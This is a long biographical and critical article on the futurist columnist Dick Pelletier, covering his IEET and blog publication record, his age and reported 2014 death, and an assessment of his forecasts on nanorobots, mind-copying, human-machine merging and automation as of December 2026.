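# Dick Pelletier: career of the "Positive Futurist" columnist and IEET contributor

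## Who was Dick Pelletier, and how did he describe himself?

Dick Pelletier was a columnist in the United States who wrote short, cheerful pieces, usually one a week, about the science and technology of the coming decades. He blogged as the "Positive Futurist" and reportedly died on 22 July 2014, in his early eighties. Readers today are most likely to find his name on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that posted about a hundred of his articles between January 2013 and June 2014, or on one of the smaller sites that shared its interest in longer lives and smarter machines. Nobody seems to have written his biography. The facts about him come from the line or two under his articles, asides in his columns, and an email that an editor quoted in 2012.

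### Futurists, transhumanists and IEET

The word "futurist" has no fixed meaning. Some people who use the title study possible futures for governments or companies, and give the bad ones as much attention as the good. The research scientist and philosopher Samuel McKee, in *Our culture needs to defeat dystopia*, uses it more narrowly. For McKee, futurism is "a position of science optimism", and a futurist is someone who pictures the best future that science and engineering could bring, works towards it, and carries the case for it into the media and the classroom. That is a campaigner's definition and plenty of forecasters would reject it, but it fits Pelletier well. (If McKee is right, a "positive futurist" is a futurist twice over. Pelletier evidently thought the adjective worth having.)

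*Replacing the Human Brain* (Pelletier, 2012) is a fair example of a futurist column, written in a few hundred words for readers with no training in the subject. It appeared in a journal of the Terasem Movement, an organisation that promotes technological immortality. Pelletier begins by reporting that researchers at the University of Southern California had used carbon nanotubes to build a working artificial synapse, the junction across which nerve cells signal to each other. He concedes at once that this is a long way from a synthetic brain, since real brains keep growing new cells and connections. He then cites two forecasts. Ray Kurzweil, who wrote *The Singularity Is Near*, expects machines more powerful than the brain, and the nanoengineer John Burch expects us to swap our brain cells for tougher and faster ones over about six months. Pelletier gives a date of 2050, or at any rate the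 second half of the century. He raises the objection that all this might make us less human and replies briefly on behalf of unnamed "proponents", then closes with his own verdict and a question to the reader.

The columnist does very little of the forecasting in such a piece himself. He chooses the material, sets a real experiment beside a distant possibility, and keeps the tone friendly. That pairing is also the form's greatest weakness. Burch had published his prediction in 2006, and Pelletier gives no reason to think that the nanotube synapse made it more likely, but a reader who sees both in the same short article may well assume that one supports the other.

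Most of the editors who ran these columns were sympathetic to transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to extend their lives and abilities beyond present human limits. Someone can hold this view without making forecasts, or can predict that humans will merge with their machines and be appalled at the prospect. Pelletier predicted such things and welcomed them, but he called himself a "futurist" in his 2012 byline. It was mostly his editors who placed him among transhumanists, or among "immortalists", who make the defeat of death their main cause.

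The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the bioethicist James Hughes incorporated IEET in the United States in 2004 as a non-profit. Bostrom had also co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. IEET's stated mission is to spread ideas about how new technology could make people in democracies freer and happier and help them flourish. Its supporters call this outlook technoprogressive, meaning roughly that they want the technology and want democratic politics to guide it. IEET ran nearly all of Pelletier's articles under the heading Ethical Technology, though they contain little ethics in the philosopher's sense. No source records him holding a post or fellowship at the institute, but he contributed very regularly.

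### What the author notes claim

The fullest biographical note printed with Dick Pelletier's articles appeared on Transhumanity, a transhumanist website. According to the note, he was a weekly columnist who wrote for "numerous publications", had appeared on television shows, and blogged as the Positive Futurist. Writers often supply these notes themselves, so they are closer to self-description than to reporting.

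The word "weekly" is accurate. IEET's list of his articles has twenty-six entries for the first half of 2014, when he was past eighty, and they were posted five to nine days apart. He may have written the columns at a different pace, but IEET could hardly have posted a new one every week for six months unless he was producing them at about that rate.

"Numerous publications" is harder to verify because "numerous" is vague. IEET, a Terasem journal and at least one anthology published him, so the plural is accurate. Whether the total qualifies as "numerous" depends on whether one counts sites that only copied his columns from elsewhere.

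Pelletier certainly wrote a blog. He put its address in his 2012 byline for the Terasem journal, and Hank Pellissier, an editor who knew him and was then managing director of IEET, gave the same address in print that year. In *Sixty Years Old*, a comic essay about his own hopes of living forever, Pellissier (2012) introduced Pelletier as "an Arizona columnist and blogger at The Positive Futurist" and as someone with a similar name who was even more optimistic than he was.

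Only the Transhumanity note mentions television. Neither Pellissier's essay nor Pelletier's own byline does. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Human Destiny is to Eliminate Death*, a web announcement of 3 July 2013 for an anthology of the same name, calls him "a weekly columnist who writes about future science and technologies for numerous publications", which is close to the Transhumanity wording without the television shows. The omission proves nothing, since contributor notes are short and editors trim them. The television claim may well be true, but anyone repeating it should attribute it to the Transhumanity note.

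These notes are also not independent of one another. Pellissier edited the anthology, and according to the contributor notes that the Lifeboat Foundation posted, he had also founded and directed Transhumanity after serving as managing director of IEET. When the same phrases appear in several of these places, they were probably copied from one standard note, so the agreement adds little to what Pelletier or his editor first wrote. The dates on IEET's list are better evidence that the column was weekly than any number of notes that call it "weekly".

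Pelletier's byline in the Terasem journal lists him in Las Vegas, Nevada, but Pellissier, writing for the same publisher in the same year, put him in Arizona. Pelletier may have moved, or Pellissier may have been careless, since Las Vegas is a short drive from the Arizona border. Las Vegas is more likely for 2012 because contributors generally supply their own bylines.

None of these descriptions includes a degree, a profession or an employer. The omission is easy to notice in the anthology announcement, which lists a doctorate and two other degrees for Martine Rothblatt, the founder of Terasem, and medical qualifications for Marios Kyriazis, and identifies Maria Konovalenko as a molecular biophysicist. Pelletier is listed simply as a columnist. His byline in the Terasem journal is "Futurist and science/technology columnist". He did not present himself as a scientist, and in his columns he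 usually attributed technical claims to people he called experts.

No known interview, forum profile or "About" page gives Pelletier's training or his occupation before he became a columnist. He was already past eighty when the surviving descriptions of him appeared, so this gap in the record covers nearly all of his adult life.

### Age and outlook

The best source for Pelletier's age is the email that Pellissier quoted, in which Pelletier said he was eighty-one. Pellissier's essay came out in 2012 and has footnotes from that spring and June, so Pelletier was born in 1930 or 1931 if the email was recent. His columns are consistent with this. In April 2013, at the end of *The difference between people and machine will blur*, Pelletier (2013) called himself "this octogenarian writer", which by itself would allow any birth date from 1923 to 1933. That October, IEET posted his column "83 years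 of technology advances; but best yet to come". If the eighty-three years were his own, 1930 is the more likely birth year, but the title alone is weak evidence.

In the email, Pelletier told Pellissier that some doctors put his biological age in the late fifties or early sixties, but he didn't name the doctors or say how they measured it. He advised eating as healthily as possible and working the body as hard as it could stand. He said it was most important to believe, "with all your heart", that one's own routine was the right one and would last until better technology came along. The aim was "a successful bridge into a nanotechnology era", which he expected in the 2030s or 2040s. He used "nanotechnology" to mean engineering at the scale of molecules, and hoped that machines small enough to work inside the body would repair the damage of ageing.

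Advocates of life extension often reason this way, arguing that a person doesn't have to live until ageing is cured, only until the first treatment that adds enough years to reach the next. Pelletier's age made this harder. He was born in 1930, so he would turn 100 in 2030 and be nearly 120 by the end of the 2040s, close to the longest human life on record. Pellissier, about twenty years younger, was counting on 2045, when he would be 93, and gave himself at least an even chance of living that long. Pelletier gave no odds but wrote, "I have no doubts that I will survive to enjoy an indefinite lifespan".

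He was less categorical in his columns, where he tended to use the first person only in the last paragraph. At the end of the 2012 piece on artificial brains, he admits to a "yuck" factor at the thought of replacing his own, but approves of the procedure anyway. In April 2013 he welcomed the human-machine future on the condition that he "survive the decades ahead". In *Your nanorobotics future* (Pelletier, 2014), which IEET first posted in May 2014, he counted himself among the "future watchers" who dreamed of saying goodbye to ageing. It is probably safer not to read a slow loss of confidence into these remarks, which go from having no doubts to setting a condition to describing a dream. He made the first in an email to a fellow enthusiast and the others in public, and people are often bolder in correspondence.

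Optimism seems to have been Pelletier's method as well as his temperament. In the email, belief ranks above diet and exercise, and in February 2013 IEET posted a column of his titled "Talking about positive future could help make it happen". If he meant the title literally, he saw his cheerful columns as a small way to help bring about the future they described, which is the closest he comes to stating an aim. A writer who believes this has a reason to play down bad news, so his readers have a reason to discount his confidence.

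### The report of his death

The only source for Pelletier's date of death is a personal blog. IEET reposted the nanorobot column on 17 December 2014, and the blogger copied the text and added some abusive remarks. The copy ends with an author note, according to which Pelletier "was a weekly columnist" and "passed away on July 22, 2014". IEET's list of his articles includes the original May posting but not the December repost. No obituary that mentions the columns has turned up, nor has any announcement of his death by IEET. Several other men have had the same name, so an obituary for a Dick Pelletier would not confirm the date unless it could be linked to the columnist.

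There are nevertheless decent reasons to believe the note. Its first sentence matches the anthology's 2013 contributor note word for word, apart from the change of tense, as one would expect if an editor had updated the existing text. The blogger's copy has "#21" in front of the title, and IEET had numbered several of Pelletier's columns in the same way the previous December, so the copy looks like a genuine IEET post. The timing of his last column also fits. After six months without a gap of more than nine days, IEET's list ends on 30 June 2014, about three weeks before the reported death, though it would look the same if he had fallen ill or retired. Going by the email, he was eighty-three or eighty-four.

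## Where were his columns published?

Pelletier was publishing his columns on his own blog, Positive Futurist, by 2007. IEET began carrying them too in the second half of 2012 and soon became his main outlet. A few other futurist and transhumanist publications ran one or two pieces each. He may also have written for newspapers, but no source names one.

IEET's list of his articles starts only in January 2013. The best guide to the earlier ones is *Resources on Indefinite Life Extension* (Stolyarov, 2012), a long page of links that Gennady Stolyarov II, editor of the web magazine The Rational Argumentator, began in February 2012 and kept adding to until November 2015. It has close to thirty entries for Pelletier, each with the name of the outlet and most with a full date. Stolyarov seems to have been careful, since three of his entries for early 2013 also appear on IEET's list with the same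 titles and dates. But he was collecting material on life extension, so he had little reason to include Pelletier's columns on topics such as time travel or alien life.

| Outlet | Earliest dated item | Latest dated item | Source of the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive Futurist | 2007 (no month) | 20 November 2012 | Stolyarov |
| IEET | 4 August 2012 | 30 June 2014, then a repost on 17 December 2014 | Stolyarov, IEET's list and a reader's copy |
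| The Futurist | August 2012 | the same item | Stolyarov |
| Terasem journal | 2012 | the same item | the journal |
| Transhumanity | 25 October 2012 | the same item | Stolyarov |
| Immortal Life | 19 March 2013 | the same item | Stolyarov |
| KurzweilAI | 23 July 2014 | the same item | the article's own date |

### The blog

Positive Futurist is the oldest of these outlets, and its record is the hardest to reconstruct. Stolyarov's first entry for it, "Indefinite lifespan possible for many alive today, experts say", is listed under 2007 with no month. His next is from 6 March 2012 and concerns the Russia 2045 conference, where the media entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov was promoting a plan to house human minds in artificial bodies. The gap of nearly five years is probably due more to Stolyarov's reading than to a pause in Pelletier's writing. Once Stolyarov had started his page, he added new columns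 as they came out, nine of them between March and July 2012. Pellissier names two others, one forecasting a fountain of youth within twenty years and the other about immortal bodies, but gives no dates.

If Pelletier wrote a column every week from 2007 until the summer of 2014, he wrote well over three hundred, and IEET's list covers less than a third of them. But the evidence for a weekly pace comes from 2013 and 2014, and he may have written less often before then.

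The last column that Stolyarov credits to the blog, on the future of space travel, dates from 20 November 2012. From 10 December he credits only IEET. Pelletier may have stopped posting to the blog once a larger site was publishing everything he wrote. Or he may have continued to post in both places, and Stolyarov may have found IEET more convenient to link to.

### IEET, 2012 to 2014

The earliest dated IEET column is "Cognitive Machines Offer Many Benefits to Humanity", from 4 August 2012. Stolyarov credits it and four other columns from that August and September to "Positive Futurist and IEET". Pelletier apparently put these columns on his blog, and IEET also ran them by agreement. Stolyarov gives only one date for each column, so the order of publication is uncertain. He credits five columns from December 2012 to IEET alone.

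None of those ten is on IEET's own list, which has exactly 100 entries, dated from 7 January 2013 to 30 June 2014. The round total and the missing early columns suggest that the page shows at most 100 articles and has dropped the rest. The number of posts is therefore at least 110. The list also seems to have stopped updating before December 2014, because it lacks that month's repost.

The list has 74 entries for 2013 and 26 for the first half of 2014. From 8 January to 18 June 2013, a column went up every Tuesday, except in two weeks when it went up on Wednesday. Later in the year the usual day shifted to Monday. This regularity is what one would expect of a writer with a deadline, and the weekly series accounts for most of the list.

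IEET posted other pieces in between. It ran eleven columns in January 2013, including four on consecutive days from 7 to 10 January. Pelletier is unlikely to have been writing that fast at eighty-two, so the institute was probably posting older material. Some of the extra posts also look like repeats under shorter titles. "Future Technology Could Eliminate the Need to Eat Food" ran in January 2013 and "End of Eating Food" in May, and a February column about simulating the dead seems to have reappeared in July. There were three more reposts that December, so the hundred entries probably include about ninety-five different columns.

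Pelletier also appears to have updated old columns. Transhumanity ran "82 Years of Technology Advances; but best yet to come" in October 2012, and a year later IEET ran the same title with 83 in place of 82. The change makes it more likely that the number was his age and that he was born in 1930. "New you by 2022" appeared on the blog in October 2012, and "New you in ten years" appeared at IEET the following October. The titles alone don't show how much of the text he rewrote, but the forecast was still ten years away a year later, which is relevant when judging his predicted dates.

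Pelletier's columns on the IEET list resemble a newspaper's popular science page more than the output of a think tank. About a quarter of the titles mention ageing, death or longer life. Among the rest, he wrote three columns about time travel, three about jobs lost to automation and four about the search for extraterrestrial life. He also wrote about surveillance, bio-weapons, household robots, monogamy and whether the Big Bang theory was wrong, and his seasonal pieces described Thanksgiving in 2063 and Christmas in 2038. Seventeen of the hundred titles contain the word "expert" or "experts", usually soon followed by "say" or "predict".

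IEET gives titles to some of its writers. Its *Senior Fellows* page includes the novelist David Brin, a fellow since 2010, and Marshall Brain, who founded the website HowStuffWorks. Because that page is current, it is poor evidence of who held a title in 2014. Pelletier's author notes are more useful, since people with a fellowship generally mention it, and none of his notes lists one. IEET had every reason to mention a connection in the note under its own December 2014 repost but, judging by the surviving copy, called him only a weekly columnist. IEET therefore probably published his work without giving him a title.

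### One editor, several websites

The endorsements of Pelletier's work in Transhumanity, Immortal Life and the anthology *Human Destiny is to Eliminate Death* all came from one person, Pellissier, who founded Immortal Life after his time at IEET and Transhumanity. He was still at IEET in 2012, when the institute published its first known Pelletier column. Nobody has recorded who first brought Pelletier to IEET, but Pellissier is the obvious candidate.

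This reduces the number of people who chose to publish him, but Pellissier wasn't the only one. IEET was still posting a column a week in June 2014, about a year or more after Pellissier left. Someone else there evidently liked the columns, or at least liked having a dependable supply.

Several outlets often published the same column. One about life after the end of ageing appeared at IEET and at Immortal Life on the same day, 19 March 2013. The easiest explanation is that Pelletier sent his columns to several editors at once. The piece also appeared in the anthology a few months later. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, four of the book's thirty-six essays were his, and IEET had posted three of them between January and March 2013. The fourth, "Nanotech to Eliminate Disease, Old Age; Even Poverty", is not on IEET's list under that title.

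IEET's page also lists a second anthology from 2013 under his name, *Longevitize!*, edited by Franco Cortese. Cortese had essays in the first book and was co-managing director of Immortal Life, so this book also came from people who already knew Pelletier's work.

Two of his pieces from 2012 appeared outside Pellissier's websites. One is the piece on artificial brains in the Terasem journal, although Pellissier wrote for Terasem too. The other is "Timeline to the 22nd Century", which Stolyarov credits to The Futurist in August 2012. He presumably means the magazine of the World Future Society, an American membership organisation for people interested in forecasting. It is unclear from the entry whether the column ran in the printed magazine or only on the society's website. If it was in print, The Futurist is the most conventional publication known to have published his work.

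### Did newspapers carry the column?

The words "weekly columnist" and "numerous publications" suggest newspapers. Pellissier's description of him as "an Arizona columnist" also suggests this, since columnists aren't usually identified with a state unless a paper there prints them. The columns were short and simple and had newspaper-style headlines, so they would have suited a local paper.

This evidence suggests that Pelletier's columns ran in newspapers, but nothing confirms it, and no paper or date can be named. Pellissier calls Pelletier a columnist, then immediately gives the blog's address and mentions no newspaper. Stolyarov linked to many newspaper articles, from The New York Times to the Palm Beach Daily News, but every Pelletier item on his page comes from a blog, a futurist magazine or a transhumanist website.

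Syndication is an even stronger claim, because a syndicated columnist sells the same piece to many papers, normally through an agency that takes a share of the fee and puts its name on the copy. Pelletier's author notes mention no agency, and there is no record of anyone paying him for a column. The only evidence for syndication is the phrase "numerous publications", which could refer to the futurist outlets alone. He could still have had a column in a small Arizona or Nevada paper. Local papers of that period often left little trace online, but a search of printed archives might settle the matter.

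### After July 2014

Pelletier's name appeared on new posts at least twice after 22 July 2014, the reported date of his death. KurzweilAI, the technology news site that Ray Kurzweil founded, has an article dated 23 July 2014 and signed "Richard (Dick) Pelletier". He could have submitted it days or weeks earlier. The columnist's other known bylines all use just "Dick", and the shared name doesn't prove that he wrote this article. But he probably did, since it's unlikely that a second Dick Pelletier was writing for a futurist website that same week.

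The other item is the nanorobot column, which IEET first posted on 6 May 2014 and reposted on 17 December with "#21" in front of the title. The number almost certainly belongs to a year-end countdown. In December 2013 IEET had reposted four of Pelletier's columns with numbers: 16 on the 14th, 10 on the 20th, 6 on the 24th and 3 on the 27th. The numbers fall by one a day, which would put number 1 on 29 December. Pelletier had four of the top sixteen places that year. If IEET kept the same pace in 2014, that year's countdown would have finished on 6 January 2015.

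IEET was most likely ranking its most-read articles of the year, though no source states the criterion. Two details from 2013 fit this explanation but don't prove it. The column at number 6, about robots as lovers, was only three weeks old, and its subject seems more likely to have attracted many readers quickly than to have persuaded editors that it was among the year's best. The column at number 3, on parallel worlds, has no earlier posting on the 2013 list under that title. It may have first appeared in 2012 and continued to attract readers, which would count in a ranking by traffic but not in a selection of the year's new work.

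In December 2014 a hostile blogger reposted one of Pelletier's columns, pasting in part of the text twice. There is no sign that the blogger asked permission. Along with the swearing, the blogger complains that futurists never allow for evil. The copy survives with the byline, the IEET heading and the date of posting, which makes it more useful to a historian than many friendlier reposts would be. It is also the only clear case of a reader copying a whole column, since Stolyarov only linked to them.

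A fair amount is still online. IEET has kept its list of a hundred titles and at least some of the columns, including *The difference between people and machine will blur* (Pelletier, 2013), which was number 10 in the 2013 countdown. The Terasem piece, the anthology's contents page and Stolyarov's links are also online. Little beyond a few titles remains from the blog's early years, when he probably wrote most of his work.

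## What did his columns say, and how have the forecasts fared?

Pelletier liked to build a column from a scene set in the future, an expert or two, a machine and a date. The nanorobot column that IEET posted in May 2014 has all four. In its scene, you walk into a "wellness center" and tell the receptionist, an avatar, that you are 110 and would like to be 20-something again. A nurse sends billions of tiny robots through your skin, and you need nothing more until next year. Pelletier admits that this sounds like science fiction, then turns to Robert Freitas, who designs medical nanorobots (so far only on paper) and had recently discussed them in an interview with Ray Kurzweil. Pelletier then describes the machines, with figures, and reports in the last paragraph that Freitas thought nanorobots could be in clinical trials by the mid-2020s.

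Pelletier gives no date for the wellness centre, but a reader could easily think it was due in the 2020s. A first clinical trial is a long way from a yearly treatment at a walk-in clinic, and most drugs that enter trials never reach patients.

Pelletier also expects home nanofactories, machines that assemble products from atoms and molecules, to make the robots from nearly free materials. Drug companies would keep a role through patents, design and regulation, and could take on the liability, because patients need someone to sue. He adds that nobody wants "robots gone wild" in their body. This is the only passage in the column where he allows that a machine might be defective, and the remedy he offers is a lawsuit after the injury has happened.

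### The respirocyte on paper

Pelletier describes the respirocyte, Freitas's proposed artificial red blood cell, more fully than any other machine. It is a spherical pressure tank made of carbon atoms in a diamond pattern, with rotors that pick out and store oxygen and carbon dioxide molecules. According to Pelletier, each one has 18 billion atoms and holds 9 billion gas molecules, "200 times the capacity of human blood cells". Someone with respirocytes in the blood could run at full speed for fifteen minutes without breathing.

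The 18 billion and the 9 billion are Freitas's own figures. The 200 is roughly his too, but it compares equal volumes, which Pelletier doesn't mention. In Freitas's 1998 paper, a given volume of respirocytes delivers 236 times as much oxygen to the tissues as the same volume of red cells. A single red blood cell contains about 270 million haemoglobin molecules, each able to carry four molecules of oxygen, so a full cell holds about a billion. A respirocyte carrying 9 billion gas molecules would hold only about nine times as many. Pelletier also doesn't say how many respirocytes the runner would need, and the fifteen minutes depend on that.

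He is less careful about the microbivore, a proposed artificial white blood cell that would catch and digest bacteria. Pelletier says it would clear an infection in "hours or less", compared with "weeks or months" for antibiotics. Freitas, who designed it, had written in a 2009 article for Life Extension Magazine that it would take minutes or hours, compared with the "days or weeks" that antibiotics often need. Pelletier may have taken his version from the Kurzweil interview, but few courses of antibiotics last for months, and his figures make the robot's advantage look larger than Freitas claimed.

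Readers in 2014 could not have guessed that the respirocyte was a design from the mid-1990s. In an essay on the website Writings by Ray Kurzweil, Freitas dates the design work to 1995 and 1996, and calls the respirocyte "relatively simple" by the standards of the field. He lists the original technical paper under 1998 in his online bibliography, *Nanomedicine, Nanorobotics, Nanofactories, Molecular Assemblers and Machine-Phase Nanotechnology Publications*. Nobody had built a respirocyte by 2014. Pelletier does not say outright that anyone had, but he calls Freitas's designs "creations" and switches from what they "would" do to what they "will" do.

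He also leaves out a dispute over this approach. The physicist Richard Jones had attacked it in "Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture", and Freitas and his collaborator Ralph Merkle wrote a reply in 2008. Jones doubted that rigid diamond machinery would work in the warm, wet, constantly jostling conditions inside a body. The title of Freitas and Merkle's online reply referred to the "research challenges" of their own route. Even in a six-hundred-word column, one sentence on this would have told readers that the engineering was in question as well as the date.

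### One species by 2100

In his April 2013 column, *The difference between people and machine will blur*, Pelletier makes the forecast in his own voice, with no opening scene or experts. That makes the column a better guide to what he believed.

He starts by predicting that AI and robots will pass human intelligence and learn to copy themselves, each generation cleverer than the last. He calls the result an "information explosion" (the usual phrase is "intelligence explosion"). Meanwhile, people will put nanobots into their bodies to kill germs and cancer cells, then into their brains for modest jobs such as improving memory. As the nanobots become more capable, people will direct them to replace living neurons with faster artificial ones and to rewrite the brain's "software". They will then be able to connect to the machines, share their intelligence and send thoughts to one another. Eventually,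 no cell in the body will be biological. People will keep adopting the robots' new abilities while robots become more like people, until there is a single species, perhaps by the end of the century. The change will begin in the late 2030s and proceed "one benign, safe change at a time".

Little of this was new. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had written in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) that we would eventually use nanotechnology to replace our brains entirely. In *Human Body Version 2.0*, an essay from about 2003, Kurzweil described nanobots the size of blood cells rebuilding the digestive system and "just about everything else". He also described present-day health advice as a bridge to biotechnology, and biotechnology as a bridge to nanotechnology, much like the "successful bridge" in Pelletier's email to Pellissier. Pelletier seems to have added the timetable and the reassurance.

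Pelletier's reassurance fails because a gradual change can still be dangerous. Even if every upgrade passes its tests and helps the patient, after twenty of them he may depend completely on whoever maintains the software in his head, though no single step looked dangerous. Pelletier also gives no reason to expect each step to be safe. He names no regulator, test or way to undo a change that goes badly.

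Pelletier also has machines improving explosively while humans change over several decades. On that account, the machines would be far ahead before most people had replaced many neurons, and the outcome would depend on whether the machines still did what people wanted. Pelletier writes that we will "direct" the bots but says no more about it. James Hughes, one of IEET's founders, had been more careful in a 2007 talk, *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* He too thought machine minds greater than ours were very likely within fifty years, but he immediately turned to the steps needed to keep them from threatening everyone else.

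Pelletier doesn't argue that merging with machines would itself keep people safe, though a defender could reasonably say that people who share the machines' intelligence have less to fear from them. That argument would explain why he puts the two developments side by side, but it wouldn't address the period before the merge.

### Copies, children and the far future

In December 2012, IEET posted Pelletier's column *Why I View the Future with Optimism*, which forecast that "mind-copying" would remove nearly all risk of death. He answered readers' comments on it at length, and the exchange shows more about his views than the columns do. One reader objected that a copy of you isn't you, because you would feel none of its joy or pain, and if it were made while you were still alive there would plainly be two people.

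Pelletier replied that a copy in an android body would be close enough to satisfy most relatives and acquaintances, and that the alternative was to let the person die. The reader answered that the person dies anyway. Pelletier then described someone who suffers a fatal accident and wakes at once in a new body, with death "no more disruptive than a bee sting". This assumes that the same person would wake, which is what the reader disputed. The neuron-by-neuron replacement in the April 2013 column is easier to defend, because the original and the copy never exist at the same time. Pelletier used both ideas and doesn't seem to have thought the difference important.

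Pelletier told readers that however many artificial parts he acquired, he would always consider himself "human; not post-human or trans-human; just human". As a humanist, he rejected life after death as too close to religion. He suggested that non-biological people could have children by growing a body of any age they liked and loading a simulated mind into it. When a reader later asked about procreation, he instead described explorers who would travel to a distant star, reproduce by the millions from local materials and move on to the next star. He thought that within a century or two humanity might give up matter altogether and "would not even need a planet".

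Pelletier conceded that this sounded more like science fiction than science, but asked who two hundred years ago would have dreamed of today's entertainment and communications. The argument is weak because past surprises support every strange forecast equally, including the grim ones. He returned to the distant future in his last weekly column for IEET, "Wild ride ahead", and in the KurzweilAI article of July 2014.

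### An optimist by design

The same December 2012 column contains his plainest account of his method. He thought the media dwelt on technology gone wrong and left people with "more hopelessness than hope", so he concentrated on the benefits and touched lightly on the rest. Critics might find some of the pieces excessively optimistic, he wrote, but "this extreme positive slant is by design". (IEET's page for the column also has the note giving 22 July 2014 as the date of his death, so the date does not rest on the hostile blogger's copy alone.)

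To his credit, he admitted the slant. But someone who read only the nanorobot column would not have known about it, and in *Humanity becomes technology*, from January 2013, he wrote as though his optimism simply followed from the evidence. He found it "difficult to imagine a negative outcome" after eighty-two years of amazing changes, but that argument rests on one long and apparently fortunate life.

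Pelletier devoted some columns to risk, so the hostile blogger who complained that such writers never allow for evil was overstating the case. IEET lists columns titled "The Singularity promises great benefits, but can we brave the risks" and "Tomorrow's Wars: bio-weapons, mind-control; is nothing sacred?", as well as two on surveillance. Automation was the worry he returned to most clearly, with columns on jobs in April and September 2013 and June 2014. In the June title, "Jobs lost to automation" is followed by "Doom and gloom?" and then "Maybe not, expert says". Risk hardly figures in his columns on nanorobots and the merge.

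In the title of the September 2013 column, he cited a report that half of US jobs "may be lost" to automation within twenty years. This was evidently the work of Carl Benedikt Frey and Maike Osborne at Oxford, announced four days earlier, which estimated how many Americans worked in occupations that computers might be able to take over. In *Half of jobs to be lost to computerisation?* (2013), the Oxford Martin School reported that nearly half of US jobs "could be susceptible" over the next two decades. A job can be susceptible for years without anyone losing it, because employers also consider cost, law and what customers will accept. Pelletier's headline blurs this distinction, though he did write "may", and the university's headline blurs it too.

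### The forecasts that have come due

Many of Pelletier's forecasts state flatly that something will happen. Others say that something "could" or "may" happen, and no outcome could refute these if they were taken strictly. They would then be useless to a reader, so it is fairer to score all the forecasts as ordinary predictions. Three forecasts in the table, on claytronics, the end of ageing and the loss of jobs, come only from titles on IEET's list.

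| Forecast | Whose it was | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer with 36.8 petaflops and 3.2 petabytes of memory | Unnamed experts | 2020 | Met |
| Shape-shifting "claytronics" | Unnamed experts | 2020 | Missed |
| Organ and tissue replacement ends ageing | Unclear | Mid-2020s | Missed |
| Nanorobots in clinical trials | Freitas | Mid-2020s | Missed, for the machines he described |
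| Human-level robots that every family can afford | Pelletier, naming no source | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Home nanofactories | Unnamed experts | Early 2030s | Not yet due |
| Half of US jobs lost | Pelletier's version of Frey and Osborne | 2033 | Not yet due |
| Mind-copying | Pelletier | Late 2030s, or 2050 | Not yet due |
| Humans and machines a single species | Pelletier | About 2100 | Not yet due |

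The successful forecast concerned the computing power needed to simulate a human brain. Pelletier had mentioned the two figures because the Blue Brain Project hoped to complete such a simulation by 2030. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which took first place in the world rankings in June 2020, exceeded both on schedule. The Blue Brain Project ended in 2024 after working mainly on rodent brains, without the understanding of the brain that was expected to follow from the hardware.

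Claytronics, a scheme for swarms of tiny modules that rearrange themselves into any object, is still a research idea. Nobody has built a respirocyte or microbivore, so neither kind of nanorobot has entered a clinical trial. Freitas's bibliography, which runs to an April 2024 paper on nanorobots for hair care, consists of designs, simulations, patents and theory. His home page still calls medical nanorobotics a "future field", though he may not have revised that text for years. Some laboratories use the word "nanorobot" for much simpler things, such as particles that they steer with magnets. A trial of one of those might satisfy the wording of the forecast, but it would not be a trial of the machine that was supposed to make a 110-year-old young.

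The period covered by the jobs estimate ends in about seven years. Far fewer than half of American jobs have disappeared, but Frey and Osborne had not predicted that half would. Other researchers soon produced much lower figures, mostly by assessing the separate tasks within a job instead of the occupation as a whole. The Journalist's Resource cites a 2016 White House report that gives a range of 9 to 47 per cent for the share of jobs that machines could make irrelevant within two decades. The 47 per cent figure, which Pelletier repeated, is Frey and Osborne's.

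His forecasts about machine intelligence have held up best. The strongest AI systems now outperform most specialists at mathematics and programming, which few people expected in 2013, and a forecast of human-level intelligence by 2030 no longer seems eccentric. Pelletier was writing about deep learning, the technique behind these systems, in January 2014. He also expected molecular nanotechnology to produce affordable android bodies, but that technology has barely advanced.

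The January 2013 column suggests why the two forecasts fared so differently. Pelletier expected cars and houses to follow the path of computers, and said Moore's Law had correctly predicted a 50 per cent gain in value for money every eighteen months. The law usually refers to the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years. That is a 32-fold increase over a decade, compared with about 15-fold on Pelletier's figure, so he understated his best evidence. But the law describes what happens when engineers keep shrinking a component, and they can't shrink a house that way. Solar panels, his other example, did become far cheaper, but through mass manufacture rather than nanotechnology.

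Pelletier's dates were inconsistent. In January 2013 he wrote that "many people" would complete the merge by mid-century, but in April he put it in the century's second half. Those two forecasts can just about be reconciled if the early adopters finish first. His dates for mind-copying are harder to reconcile. In his December 2012 column he put it in the late 2030s and wrote that the technologies were "in place now". When readers pressed him in the comments, he gave a more careful answer, moving the date to 2050 and adding that neuroscientists could not even define consciousness. The earlier date remained in the column.

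### Readers and critics

No reviewer or scholar seems to have written about the columns, so the only responses available are from readers. Pelletier said favourable comments outnumbered unfavourable ones by more than three to one. He described his readers as mostly baby boomers and older people, many of whom hoped to live to see the future he wrote about. Nobody can check the ratio, and it may be skewed because people who enjoy a cheerful column are more likely to keep reading it.

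The replies to the December 2012 column are more mixed than that. One reader, who said he was not naturally cheerful, found the deliberate optimism "somewhat uplifting". Another also valued the optimism but wanted crime taken seriously, because people determined to harm others would get the new technology too. A third, Pelletier's opponent on mind-copying, called that idea nonsense but supported research against ageing. Someone else warned that computer viruses and electromagnetic pulses could endanger a machine body. Pelletier answered that technologies "may easily have eliminated issues like viruses" by then.

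Jones, the critic of Freitas's nanorobots, also made a broader complaint about transhumanists in general that fits Pelletier well. In *The uses and abuses of speculative futurism*, on his blog Soft Machines, he worried that the main champions of radical visions had a "strong, pre-existing attachment to a particular desired outcome". Pelletier was in his eighties and hoped that nanotechnology would arrive in time to save him. That doesn't make his forecasts wrong, but it gave him a strong reason to accept Freitas's dates despite Jones's doubts.
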